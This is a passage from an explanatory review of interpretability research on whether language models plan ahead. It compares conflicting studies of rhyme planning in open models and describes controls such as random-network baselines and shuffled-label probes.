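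- *Boosting.* On prompts that a model had got wrong, multiplying the features by five greatly raised the probability of "an". This worked even in the 4- and 8-billion models, which often failed unaided.
- *Random features.* Ablating the same number of other active features occasionally did harm, but boosting them did not help.

Models usually choose "a", the more common article, and may need the noun only when they have to choose "an" instead. This would explain why the interventions hardly affected "a".

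The results could also arise if the "accountant" features raised the score of "an" directly, because their output happens to point toward it, without any step that chooses an article to fit the noun. To check, the researchers changed the planning features while freezing all the others, so that only the direct effect remained. Ablation then did less harm, and boosting lowered the probability of the right article as often as it raised it. Most of the original effect must therefore have passed through other features, such as those for writing "an".

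The model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word. To address this, the researchers used a second task, in which the model completes a sentence about a few dogs, some of which leave. It has to write "is" if one dog remains and "are" otherwise, and it is unlikely to treat "is 1" as a single word. The interventions worked there too. Small models sometimes wrote "there are 1 dog", which suggests that they could work out the number but did not use it in time to choose the verb. A third task, choosing between the Spanish articles "el" and "la", gave little evidence of planning, apparently because few planning features were active.

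Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, reached a similar conclusion about articles with a different method. In three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, they found a direction that separates words beginning with a vowel sound from other words. Although trained only on ordinary words, it also correctly classified nearly all exceptions, such as "hour" and "university". They then invented words by constructing new token vectors and asked the models to translate a Chinese sentence that contained one. Moving the invented word's vector along this direction switched the models' preference from "a" to "an". They concluded that the models forecast the coming word and use its sound to choose the article.

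These models are about as small as the ones that always wrote "a" in the Qwen-3 study. The results probably differ because the prompt in the translation task contained the noun, while the Qwen-3 models had to work it out from a description. A claim that planning appears at a certain size should therefore name the task. In both studies, the models planned only one word ahead, the shortest plan the definition allows.

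### Forward but not backward in couplets

For a longer test, Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3 models complete couplets from 985 opening lines on 43 topics. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. It usually appeared to improvise, as Anthropic's team had expected Claude to do. Near the end of the second line, features for "near the end of a line" became active, and the model then retrieved the rhyme from the end of the first line.

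The model might still have used the rhyme earlier. At the end of the first line, the researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme and injected features for a different one. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then ended the next line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Without the intervention, they rhymed only about 60% of the time, so this is good evidence of forward planning.

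To test for backward planning, the researchers took the lines that a model had written with and without the injected rhyme and removed the last word of each. They then asked the model to finish both sets while steering it towards the injected rhyme. If the model had prepared for that rhyme, the lines written with the injection should have been easier to finish with that rhyme. The injection had changed the middle of the lines, but it had not made the rhyme fit better at the end.

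The result counts against strong backward planning in these models, though less decisively than it may seem. Many words usually fit a rhyme, so a line needs little preparation for one, whereas Claude's line had to lead to "rabbit" in particular. The researchers also occasionally found features for specific words, such as one for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night". When they used such features to steer ordinary prose, larger models more often adapted the surrounding phrase to the word, but few outputs contained the word, stayed coherent and also adapted to it.

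Ameisen worked on both this study and the one on Claude, so the two are not fully independent. Later tests on open models have given conflicting results about the role of the line break.

### What "human-like" would add

A model could meet both conditions without planning as a person does. How far ahead it looks does not reliably distinguish the two, because people often do not look far ahead either. According to *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026), which draws on older psycholinguistics research, speakers and writers plan a few words, produce them and then plan again. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, describes deliberation as more demanding, in that someone may examine possible outcomes, evaluate them and choose by comparison.

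"Human-like" therefore suggests at least four further abilities. An experiment on rhyming could test each of them.

| Ability | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Weighing alternatives | Strengthen one candidate at the line break, and check whether the others weaken before the line begins |
| Judging them | Find a signal for how well each candidate fits, change only that signal, and see whether the choice changes |
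| Revising | Add a few words that rule out the planned ending, and check whether a new one takes over |
| Holding a goal over time | Put several unrelated sentences between the first line and the second, and check whether the early representation still affects the ending |

Some experiments come close to the first test. Lindsey and colleagues write that Claude was "considering multiple alternatives", because features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break. The experiments show that both words were available and that suppressing one led the model to write the other. They do not show that the model compared the two, because a model that activates every word it associates with a sound and then writes the most strongly activated one would behave the same way.

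*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) also found traces of alternatives in models trained to find paths. Before answering, these models carried more information about a correct path they did not choose than about an unrelated decoy. With ordinary next-word training, they carried 7.6 times as much on short problems and 1.45 times as much on long ones. This is also evidence that the alternative is present, but not that the model weighed it.

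Sion's preregistered test for representations of paths the model did not choose missed its criterion. The probe scored 0.020, against 0.195 for a baseline given only the text and the model's choice. An exploratory follow-up also found a flaw that could have produced a false positive. When there are few options, a probe that detects the chosen path can be used to identify the unchosen one by elimination. In a redesigned test that blocked some of these shortcuts, accuracy was 52.1%, not distinguishable from the 50% expected by chance. Sion does not conclude that such representations are absent.

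None of these studies tests whether a language model judges its candidates. Claude's preference for "rabbit" may reflect how well the word suits a line about a carrot, but nobody has isolated a signal for that fit. Revision is also untested. Claude switched to "habit" after the researchers removed the first ending, whereas in a revision the model itself would drop that ending after finding a problem with it.

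The evidence shows a model holding a goal for only one line of verse. Even then, the "rabbit" features were active only at the line break, and the model presumably used what it had stored at that position to produce later words. A model can keep a goal for much longer by writing it down in its reasoning, but then a reader can see the plan without looking at activations.

### Stronger evidence from games

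Researchers have found several of these abilities in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a grid onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned from rewards alone, without a built-in model of the game. They counted a network as a planner only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and chose actions influenced by those plans.

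The researchers trained probes to predict, from the network's activations, whether a box would later leave each square and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed a map of the planned routes. In some examples, the map first showed an obvious but impossible route, then a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving, the map predicted its later moves more accurately.

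The researchers then tried to change the plan. In levels with a short and a long route, the network normally took the short one. They altered its activations to remove the short route from the map and suggest the start of the long one. When the routes were for the player, the network solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of trials, depending on the layer, compared with 28% to 34% for interventions of similar size based on untrained probes. When the routes were for pushing a box, it did so in 56% to 81% of trials, compared with 4% to 32% with untrained probes.

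The evidence that this network evaluates its plans consisted mainly of examples. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a mechanism for this evaluation in a network of the same design. They identified 59 "path channels", which are layers of the network's internal grid that store future moves. Erasing the values in these channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%. The number of channels erased doesn't explain the difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered the share by 41.3%.

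The network's weights extend routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. An obstacle produces negative values, which spread back along the route and erase it so that another can form. When two routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. The researchers tested this suppression on a level with two equally good routes, and both routes stayed active after they cut the connections between the competing channels. They found the same mechanisms for extending routes and choosing between them in four other networks they had trained independently.

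This is much closer to weighing and revising plans than anything in the rhyming experiments. It is also easier to establish, because every square has a fixed place in the network and the rules determine which routes are possible. Taufeeque and colleagues' account of the weights applies to every level, whereas an attribution graph explains only one prompt. They used their account to predict that strengthening the route-extending weights would help with longer routes. When they multiplied those weights by 1.4, a network trained on 10 × 10 grids solved a 40 × 40 level.

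The comparison with human judgement still has limits. The network tends to pick the route that connects to the target first, which is usually the shorter one. It does not calculate and compare the routes' lengths, and the researchers exploited this tendency to make it choose the longer route.

Chess networks show why strong evidence that a system plans is not enough to predict what it will do. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) found that the network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, represents future moves and uses them to choose the present one. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended this finding to positions up to seven moves ahead and found signs that the network looks ahead along several lines of play.

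Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, then collected 8,648 puzzles in which the same network had the winning move in its middle layers but played a different one. The look-ahead mechanism was working normally, but later layers favoured safer moves. When the researchers steered against that preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. In 97% of them, the network's estimate of its winning chances had been higher for the correct move than for the one it played. A researcher who finds a plan inside a model should therefore also report how often the model carries it out.

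## Why studies of planned rhymes disagree

Anthropic's experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku led to a precise prediction. If a model plans its rhymes, changing its activations at the line break should change the word that ends the next line. Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights, so outside researchers tried the test on open models, which anyone can download. In 2026, three studies reached conclusions that conflict much more than their measurements do. One concluded that planning is universal, a second found that the line break mattered in only one of fourteen models, and a third found no plan at the line break.

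### Where a rhyme could be set

A researcher might want the second line of the couplet "She felt a sudden sense of fright, / and hoped that dawn would end the night" to rhyme with "fear" instead. They could change the model's activations in several places, and success would mean something different in each.

- *The last word of the first line.* Changing the activations at "fright" is much like changing the word that the model has read. Even a model that improvises has to look back at this word when it needs a rhyme, so its rhyme would change too.
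- *The line break.* A line break has no sound of its own. If changing the activations there changes the rhyme, the model must have stored something about the rhyme there that it uses later.
- *The position just before the rhyme.* After "would end the", the next word is the rhyme itself. A strong push towards a word can work here whether or not the model had planned anything.

It also matters whether the model has stored a particular word, such as "night", or only the requirement to rhyme with "fright", which is a weaker plan. The features found in Claude were for particular words.

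### Planning in all 23 models

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "night", and 105 first lines for each. To steer a model from one rhyme family to another, they computed the difference between its average activations on 85 lines from each family and multiplied it by 1.5. They added this vector at one position in one layer while the model read a new first line, then let it write the second line. They did this 50 times for each of 20 test lines, using the layer and position that worked best in each model.

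Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model. In all but two models, which rhymed poorly anyway, the second line ended in the new rhyme about as often as the model rhymed without steering. An improvising model would respond the same way, so this result alone is not evidence of planning.

The evidence that the models prepare for the rhyme comes from a second test. After "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", one model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The researchers removed the first line and the word "trick", then asked the model to finish "And stood for years, enduring every". The model could no longer see what the line had to rhyme with, so if it still chose words like "trick" more often than chance, the earlier words in the line must have been leading towards them.

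All 23 models did better than chance, and steered lines led towards the new rhyme about as well as ordinary lines led towards the original one. Maar and colleagues concluded that implicit planning, their term for latent planning, is "a universal mechanism" present in models with as few as 1 billion parameters.

This is good evidence that the second line contains clues to its last word, but a shared topic could provide some of those clues. After a first line that ends in "night", the model may write about stars, and that second line could easily end in "bright" even if the model wasn't trying to rhyme. Steering doesn't fully remove this problem, because a vector built from lines that end in "night", "light" and "bright" may carry their meaning as well as their sound. Researchers could have the model continue the same first lines in prose and check whether those sentences lead to the rhyme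 just as often.

The clues may also come late in the line. In Gemma2 9B, the researchers traced most of the steering effect in four couplets to two attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention block. These heads read from the end of the first line throughout the second, but usually affected word choice only near the end of the second. A model that starts preparing a rhyme two or three words ahead is planning by most definitions, but it hasn't composed the whole line around that rhyme.

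Steering at the line break gave very different results from steering at the last word, with a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Even in Gemma3 27B, the line break was not the only source of the rhyme. The researchers blocked later positions from attending to the last word, the line break, or both, and the model rhymed poorly only when they blocked both.

Steering towards a particular word was harder than steering towards a sound. When the researchers tried to make the line end in "night" or "light" specifically, they changed the word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. Most of these models may therefore carry forward something closer to a sound than to a chosen word.

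Maar and colleagues also steered answers to questions, for example from "an eye" to "a heart". The article changed in the expected direction in all 23 models. This seems to conflict with the study by Hanna and Ameisen, in which the two smallest Qwen-3 models always wrote "a". However, Maar and colleagues' prompts began with two worked examples, "a bicycle" and "an airplane", which may have made the choice between articles easier. They also kept only questions that at least two of three small models could answer.

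### A line break that matters in one model of fourteen

In *Where's the Plan?* (May 2026), Ma and Rui compared what a model stores at the line break with what it uses. They tested fourteen models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

They first trained probes to predict the rhyme word that a model would write. One probe used the activations at the line break and another used those at the first word of the second line. If the line break has a special role, the first probe should be more accurate. In Gemma-3, the gap in accuracy grew with model size, from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, it was indistinguishable from zero in models of up to 8 billion parameters and clearly positive in the largest of each family. On ordinary text, probes trained to predict the token eight positions ahead did no better than guessing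 from word frequencies.

A study that stopped there could have reported that planning emerges with scale in all three families. Ma and Rui went on to patch the activations, using five pairs of prompts whose first lines ended in words with similar meanings but different sounds, such as "fright" and "fear", or "grief" and "pain". They copied activations from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counted how often the second line then rhymed with "fear". After one successful patch at the last word, the model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear". Because the paired words mean nearly the same thing, a difference in topic is unlikely to explain the new rhyme.

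Patching the last word worked in nearly all the models, but patching the line break worked only in Gemma-3-27B, where the share of rhymes redirected peaked at 63% (95% interval 48% to 78%). In that model, the rhyme depended on the activations at the last word up to about layer 30 of 62, and on those at the line break after that, as if the model had copied the information across. Replacing the line-break activations in every layer at once redirected 67% of rhymes in Gemma-3-27B and no more than 7% in any other model. It redirected only 1% in the largest Qwen3 model and 2% in the largest Llama-3 model, although probes had found the rhyme at the line break in both.

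A line break can contain information about the rhyme simply because it attends to the preceding word. Later positions may never use that copy, since they can attend to the original word directly.

To find out how the information reached the line break in Gemma-3-27B, the researchers ranked attention heads by how strongly they attended from the line break to the last word. They then isolated this route in two steps:

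1. They ran the "fright" prompt with only the activations at the last word replaced by those for "fear", and recorded what each head then wrote at the line break.
2. They ran the original "fright" prompt again and inserted only the recorded outputs of the selected heads.

Inserting the outputs of the top five heads, all in layers 28 and 30, redirected the rhyme 57% of the time. This is 90% of the 63% rate that the researchers achieved by replacing everything at the line break in the best single layer. Randomly chosen sets of heads never redirected it. Adding more heads eventually reduced the rate, to 32% with fifteen. The result supports the claim that these five heads carry most of the rhyme information to the line break on these prompts. It doesn't rule out other sets that would also work, because the researchers tested sets in order of attention and didn't try every combination.

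All these patching rates come from five prompt pairs, with 20 samples from each. Samples from the same pair are not independent, so the researchers rightly based their interval on the pairs. At the best layer, the rate ranged from 0.40 for one pair to 0.90 for another, so a different five could have given a noticeably different average. Other evidence also supports the finding that the line break matters in this model. Steering at the line break with ten rhyme families redirected 85% to 95% of rhymes between layers 30 and 40, and Maar and colleagues had found the same model unusual using their own prompts.

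The patching experiment found strong evidence of forward planning in one model, but it measured only the final rhyme. The prompts already contained the opening words of the second line, such as "and hoped that". The researchers didn't check whether the remaining words prepared for the new ending, so they didn't test for backward planning.

### From a replication to a failure to replicate

In April 2026, Jacopin's *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* reported an independent replication of the Claude finding in two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Jacopin uses "prolepsis" to mean that a model commits to an answer early and never revises it.

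The experiment used four-line poems that stopped just before the final rhyme. One stopped at "And found a hidden passage", after a line ending in "about". Jacopin suppressed features for words that rhyme with "about" and injected a feature for "around", at each position in turn. The probability of "around" stayed near zero at every position except the last one in the prompt, where it jumped to 0.457.

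A graph of these results, like Anthropic's, is flat with a single spike, but the spike is in a different place. Claude's spike was at the line break, with a whole line still to write, while the spike in Jacopin's experiment was immediately before the rhyme, when the model had nothing left to plan. The first version of the paper nevertheless called this position "the planning site".

According to a correction Jacopin added in July, the replication supports the claim that one position matters, but not the claim about which position it is. The correction renames the position the "commitment site". It also narrows the general claim that researchers need transcoders to detect planning, which now applies only to the six other methods the paper had tested. By July, Maar and colleagues had changed rhymes in 23 models without using transcoders.

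The correction also reports a programming error. Jacopin's code had given the transcoder the vector from after an MLP block instead of the vector that enters it. This made three rhyme features in Gemma appear active just before the rhyme, with values of 0.98, 0.25 and 0.36. With the right input, all three were exactly zero. Jacopin confirmed which input was right by checking how well the transcoder reconstructed the block's output from each. The reconstruction closely matched the real output when the transcoder received the right input (a cosine similarity of 0.945 in one layer), but was worse than always predicting zero when it received the wrong one.

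The steering results did not depend on this error, because steering uses only the vectors that features add to the network. But the corrected values show that the features for the original rhyme were inactive where the intervention worked, so "suppressing" them removed nothing and instead pushed the model away from those words. Anthropic, by contrast, had suppressed features that were active in Claude.

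Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, published in September, split the original claim into three parts:

1. The intervention works at only one position.
2. That position is the line break.
3. Features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line.

The first part could also be true of a model that improvises, so the evidence for planning has to come from the other two. Jacopin tested all three on seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, using four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters.

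The first part held in all seven combinations, but the effective position was the last one in the prompt in six of them and the second-to-last in the seventh. The injected word became likely enough to change what the model wrote in only two combinations. Random features also had their greatest effect at the last position, so the spike's location is better evidence of where an intervention has the most influence than of where the model chooses its rhyme.

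Jacopin found no support for the second or third part. Features pointing to the coming rhyme were no more common at the line break than in the middle of a line, although this count used one prompt per combination. Steering at the line break didn't change the rhyme either.

That steering test had an obvious weakness, since the prompts ended just before the rhyme. Jacopin therefore cut the poems off at the preceding line break and steered there, so that the model had to write the whole last line. In Gemma, 703 of 720 lines opened with the word "around". A typical result was "Around the town, she went about", which begins with the injected word but keeps the original rhyme. Steering strongly affected the next word but had no visible effect on the ending.

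In the last experiment, which didn't use a transcoder, Jacopin took pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line and copied the entire line-break state, in every layer, from one to the other. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching, a difference that could easily be chance. The test was large enough to detect a redirect rate of about 1.4%. Gemma 2 2B kept to the original rhyme in only 28% of lines without patching, so even a perfect transfer would not have redirected every line, though it would have redirected far more than 11.

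The patching test included only this model, because Llama 3.2 1B rhymed too rarely on these poems. The two line-break states differed, so the model had stored some information about the preceding word there. As in most of the models in *Where's the Plan?*, that information did not determine the rhyme.

An earlier version of the September paper went further, stating as a finding that these models improvise. Jacopin submitted it to a workshop track on reproducibility, where three anonymous reviewers pointed out weaknesses in the evidence. One noted that features chosen for promoting a word will naturally work best just before the model writes a word, so Jacopin added the test with random features. In response to another request, Jacopin calculated that the test on whole lines, with one prompt and 20 lines per condition, could have missed any effect smaller than about 40%. Jacopin first noticed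 the injected word moving to the start of the line in the larger version of this test, which used 8,640 lines.

The published verdict is that the line-break plan was "not recovered". That wording is right for the transcoder experiments, which did not justify "refuted". Jacopin looked for features whose output points to a rhyme word, whereas Anthropic had worked backwards from a completed line to the features that caused it. Jacopin's search could have missed a plan stored in another form. For Gemma 2 2B, the patching test supports the stronger claim that, on these seven pairs, the state at the line break had almost no influence on the rhyme. None of the experiments provides evidence about Claude.

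### The studies side by side

Like Hanna and Ameisen's experiments, *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) tested couplets. The researchers gave Gemma-2-2B the same opening line about a carrot that Anthropic had given Claude. They counted a feature as planning only if it pointed to a later word and if subtracting it early changed the next word, changed at least one word in between, and removed the later word. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no feature met these criteria. Features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the last step.

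| Study | What counts as planning | Position | Method | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude experiment | An early representation of a word that also shapes the line | Line break | Transcoder features | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Injected word ended the line in 70% of 25 poems |
| Nainani and colleagues | An early feature for a later word, which also affects the next word and those in between | All positions before the rhyme | Sparse autoencoder features | Gemma-2-2B | No planning on one couplet |
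| Maar and colleagues | An early representation that changes the rhyme and leads the line towards it | Last word of first line; line break | Steering with average differences | 23 models, 1–32 billion parameters | Last word works in all; line break mainly in two |
| Hanna and Ameisen | An early representation that causes a later word and makes the words before it fit | End of first line | Transcoder features | Five models, 0.6–14 billion | Rhyme often changes in the two largest; no strong sign that the line prepares for it |
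| Ma and Rui | A state that redirects the rhyme when replaced | Last word of first line; line break | Patching | 14 models, 0.6–70 billion | Last word works in most; line break only in Gemma-3-27B |
| Jacopin, September | A plan at the line break, before the line begins | All positions | Transcoder features; patching in one model | Four models, 0.6–2.6 billion | Features work only next to the rhyme; patching the line break has almost no effect |

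### Which disagreements are real

The most visible conflict, between "universal" planning and planning in a single model, comes mainly from different definitions of planning. Maar and colleagues count a representation at the last word of the first line as planning, while Ma and Rui looked for one at the line break. Where the two studies measured the same thing, they largely agree. Both could usually change the rhyme by intervening at the last word, and both found an effect at the line break in Gemma-3-27B. Ma and Rui's fourteen models did not include Gemma2 9B, the other model that Maar and colleagues singled out.

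Jacopin's negative result at the line break is also consistent with both studies, since patching there did almost nothing in Ma and Rui's smallest models. It is not evidence against Maar and colleagues' result at the last word. Jacopin tried their steering method on three models, but at a fixed layer about 80% of the way through the network. Maar and colleagues chose the best layer for each model, which at the last word was typically an early one.

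The studies disagree about backward planning. Maar and colleagues report it in all their models, including the Qwen3 models, but Hanna and Ameisen found no strong evidence of it in couplets written by Qwen3 models. The two studies define backward planning similarly, so the disagreement probably comes from their tests.

Hanna and Ameisen steered the model towards the new rhyme while it finished each line. Because this steering already strongly favoured that rhyme, a little preparation in the earlier words might have made no visible difference. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the earlier words could influence the model's choice of rhyme. Their test can detect much weaker preparation, but it is also more likely to give a false positive when the earlier words and the rhyme merely share a topic.

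Another result from Hanna and Ameisen hints at some preparation. Without steering at the end, models returned to the original rhyme nearly 100% of the time after their original lines, but only about 60% after lines written under steering. They caution that they had selected original lines that rhymed, which inflates the first figure. To settle the question, someone could run both tests on the same lines from the same Qwen models, using pairs like "fright" and "fear" to keep the topic constant.

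Studies also have a real disagreement about the smallest models, though the evidence is thin. Maar and colleagues see weak planning in them, while Nainani and colleagues describe Gemma-2-2B as improvising. The description of Gemma-2-2B as improvising rests on one couplet, and the same model met their strict definition of planning on some programming tasks. When it was about to write code that sorts a list of digits, suppressing an early feature for "sort" made it begin a different program that never included "sort". Claims that a model "plans" or "improvises" should therefore name the task.

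Model size alone doesn't explain where planning occurs either. Jacopin suggests that a plan at the line break may appear between 2.6 billion parameters and the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku. But steering at the line break works in Gemma2 9B, while patching at the line break fails in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Something about how developers design or train the Gemma models may also matter, but no study has identified it yet.

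Newer evidence from a much larger model doesn't resolve the disagreement. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 plans ahead to end a couplet with "rabbit". The evidence, a description produced with the method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, shows that "rabbit" can be read from the activations early. The rhyme could also be read early in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, but patching the line break in those models had almost no effect.

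The strongest claim that all these studies support is probably that, in some language models, changing the activations at the end of one line of verse can change the rhyme at the end of the next, but that the position where this works differs between models and the evidence that the words in between prepare for the rhyme is mixed.

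## Controls that a false finding would fail

Jacopin's test with random features was a control, a comparison that a false finding would fail. To design one, a researcher can identify another possible cause of the result, then repeat the experiment with that cause present and the claimed one absent. If the effect is just as large, the original result doesn't support the claim.

| What else could explain the result | Control |
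|---|---|
| The method finds patterns in any network | Run it on an untrained network |
| The probe or the search would succeed with meaningless labels | Shuffle the labels |
| Any push of that size would change the output | Push in random directions |
| The prompts differ in other ways too | Use prompts that differ in one word |
| The patch carries over the answer, or the context in general | Patch from prompts with the same answer, or the same computation |
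| The finding fits only the examples that produced it | Test held-out inputs |
| The method missed an effect that exists (for negative results) | Try it where the effect is known to exist |

### A network that has learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found spots in its brain whose signals appeared to predict the emotional content of the photographs. They had deliberately left out a correction for multiple comparisons, so some spots passed the statistical test by chance.

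*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends an equivalent test for neural networks. A network with random weights can't contain a learned mechanism for recognising sentiment or grammar, so a method that finds one there is picking up something else. The paper's review of earlier work shows that this has happened with most of the main methods:

- Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most, can still look plausible after researchers randomise the weights.
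- Probes recover information from random networks with high accuracy.
- Sparse autoencoders find apparently interpretable features in them.
- Exhaustive searches of small random networks find circuits, often several incompatible ones.
- Causal abstraction, which matches the steps of a proposed algorithm to parts of a network and tests the match by intervening, can also succeed on random networks.

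The last item shows that interventions alone do not prevent this error. Probes can lead to it because even a random network turns each word into a distinctive activation. A probe trained on labelled film reviews can learn that the pattern for "dreadful" goes with bad reviews, even if nothing in the network has to do with sentiment.

The proposed remedy is to compare the trained network with random networks instead of with guessing. The researcher applies the same method to B random networks, counts the number k that score at least as well as the trained one, and computes

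p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Even with 20 random networks, p can be as low as 1/21, or about 0.048, so the test needn't take much compute.

The researchers tried this on BERT. Probes for sentiment in film reviews did far better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained network from 100 random ones at any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat the random networks only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, because much of it comes with the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers. The comparison measures what training has added, so a paper has to pass this test only if it claims that the model has learned to compute the information, rather than just that the information is present.

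Researchers can also randomise only part of a network. In another experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model. The researchers kept its trained token vectors and randomised the layers above them. Probes explained about 45% of the variation in location from the token vectors alone, and about 38% after the random layers. By the end of the network, the trained layers did clearly better than the random ones. If the researchers had compared the probes only with guessing, they would have credited the layers with location information that was largely present in the token vectors.

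Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the control to sparse autoencoders, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They made several random versions of each model. In one, they replaced all the weights with noise that had the same mean and variance as the originals. In another, they replaced all the weights except the trained token vectors. They also used each model as it was before its first training step. They trained autoencoders on 100 million tokens for each version and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder.

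A Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote an explanation of each feature. It then received passages with certain words marked, and used the explanation to judge whether those words activated the feature. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest models. Scores fell to near chance in another version, which kept the trained weights but gave a word a new random vector each time it appeared. A good score therefore seems to depend mostly on each word having a consistent vector.

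One feature from an untrained model was active on the word "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. It is easy to describe such a feature and predict when it will be active, but it detects a word and shows nothing about what the model has learned.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. Their measure was entropy:

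H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token i. With base-2 logarithms, a feature that is active on one token scores 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens scores 3. In trained models, entropy rose in the later layers, while in random models the features' activation stayed concentrated on one or a few tokens. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, only the trained version had features that were both spread over many tokens and easy to explain.

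The study covers one family of models, and it doesn't show that autoencoders learn nothing from training. An earlier Anthropic study found that such scores did distinguish trained single-layer transformers from random ones. But a high average score is not enough on its own. For example, the 95% that Tigges and colleagues report for detecting when neurons fire would be easier to interpret alongside the score for the same network with random weights.

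*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating a random network "a low bar" and makes a broader proposal, which is to treat every explanation as a statistical estimate. A circuit or a probe is a simplified model that someone has fitted to a limited sample of a network's behaviour. Its error is

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, answer predicted by e)

where e is the explanation and D measures how far apart two answers are. For a circuit that is supposed to produce the word "sea", one question might be how far the score of "sea" falls when a certain neuron is off. D would then be the gap between the fall that the circuit predicts and the real one. The researcher states which questions the explanation should answer and which kinds of explanation were allowed. The researcher also reports the error, how much the result varies with the data and random seed, and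 which rival explanations the tests excluded.

The proposal exempts exploratory work, which aims to find hypotheses. Researchers could still choose questions that favour their own explanation, but readers could at least see that choice. The proposal's experiments have so far applied the random-network test only to probes on two small models.

### Shuffled labels for a probe

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on each of a model's 48 layers to detect passages about the sea, tests each probe on 100 passages, half of them about the sea, and reports the best layer. If the labels were meaningless, each probe would be right about 50% of the time, give or take 5 points. The best of 48 independent probes would typically score about 61%. Probes on layers of the same model are not independent, so the right baseline is hard to calculate, but the researcher can measure it by shuffling the labels and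 repeating the whole search, including the choice of layer, many times.

Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, test how much of a probe's success could come from memorising words. Each word gets a random label that stays the same in every sentence, so "boat" might always be type A and "cart" always type B. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. Shuffling labels at random doesn't test for this, because it removes the consistent link between each word and its label. If a probe scores 97% at telling nouns from verbs and 92% on the random labels, memorising could explain most of its success. If it scores 60% on the random labels, the activations probably make the grammatical distinction easy to read.

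### Random directions of equal size

A large enough push in almost any direction will change what a model writes. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) studied a small transformer trained to add and subtract single digits, keeping only the last digit of the result. Pushing one version of the model along the direction for the other operation raised the share of answers that followed that operation from 4% to 94%. The most effective push of the same size in a random direction raised it to 33%. Without testing random directions, a researcher who found a direction with a 33% effect might have reported it as a discovery.

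In a large model, a push along a random direction can be too weak a control. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 1/√4,096, or 1/64, with any particular direction that the model uses, so most random pushes will barely affect the features that matter. A more demanding control is an equally long push along a direction that the model uses for something else. Yona and colleagues did this when they activated the neuron for the wrong entity.

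### Prompts that differ in one word

The earlier patching prompts about fishermen and farmers differed in more than their setting. A better pair would be "From the harbour, she walked down to the" and "From the farmhouse, she walked down to the". "Harbour" and "farmhouse" still differ in frequency and perhaps in number of tokens, so a researcher needs several pairs. In the rhyming experiments, the pair "fright" and "fear" removed another confound by keeping the meaning nearly constant.

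Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching can mislead even when the prompts are well matched. Their prompts came from the indirect-object task with Mary and John and differed only in the order of the two names. They studied patches that change an activation along only one direction.

A simplified example needs only two numbers. The first is 4 on farm prompts and 0 on sea prompts, but no later layer reads it. The second is 0 on both, although later layers would raise the score of "field" if it ever became positive. A farm prompt therefore gives (4, 0) and a sea prompt gives (0, 0), and this part of the network has no influence on the model's choice between "field" and "sea". The researcher now patches from the farm run into the sea run:

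- *Along the first number.* The activation becomes (4, 0), and nothing happens because later layers ignore the change.
- *Along the second number.* The activation stays at (0, 0), because both prompts have the same value.
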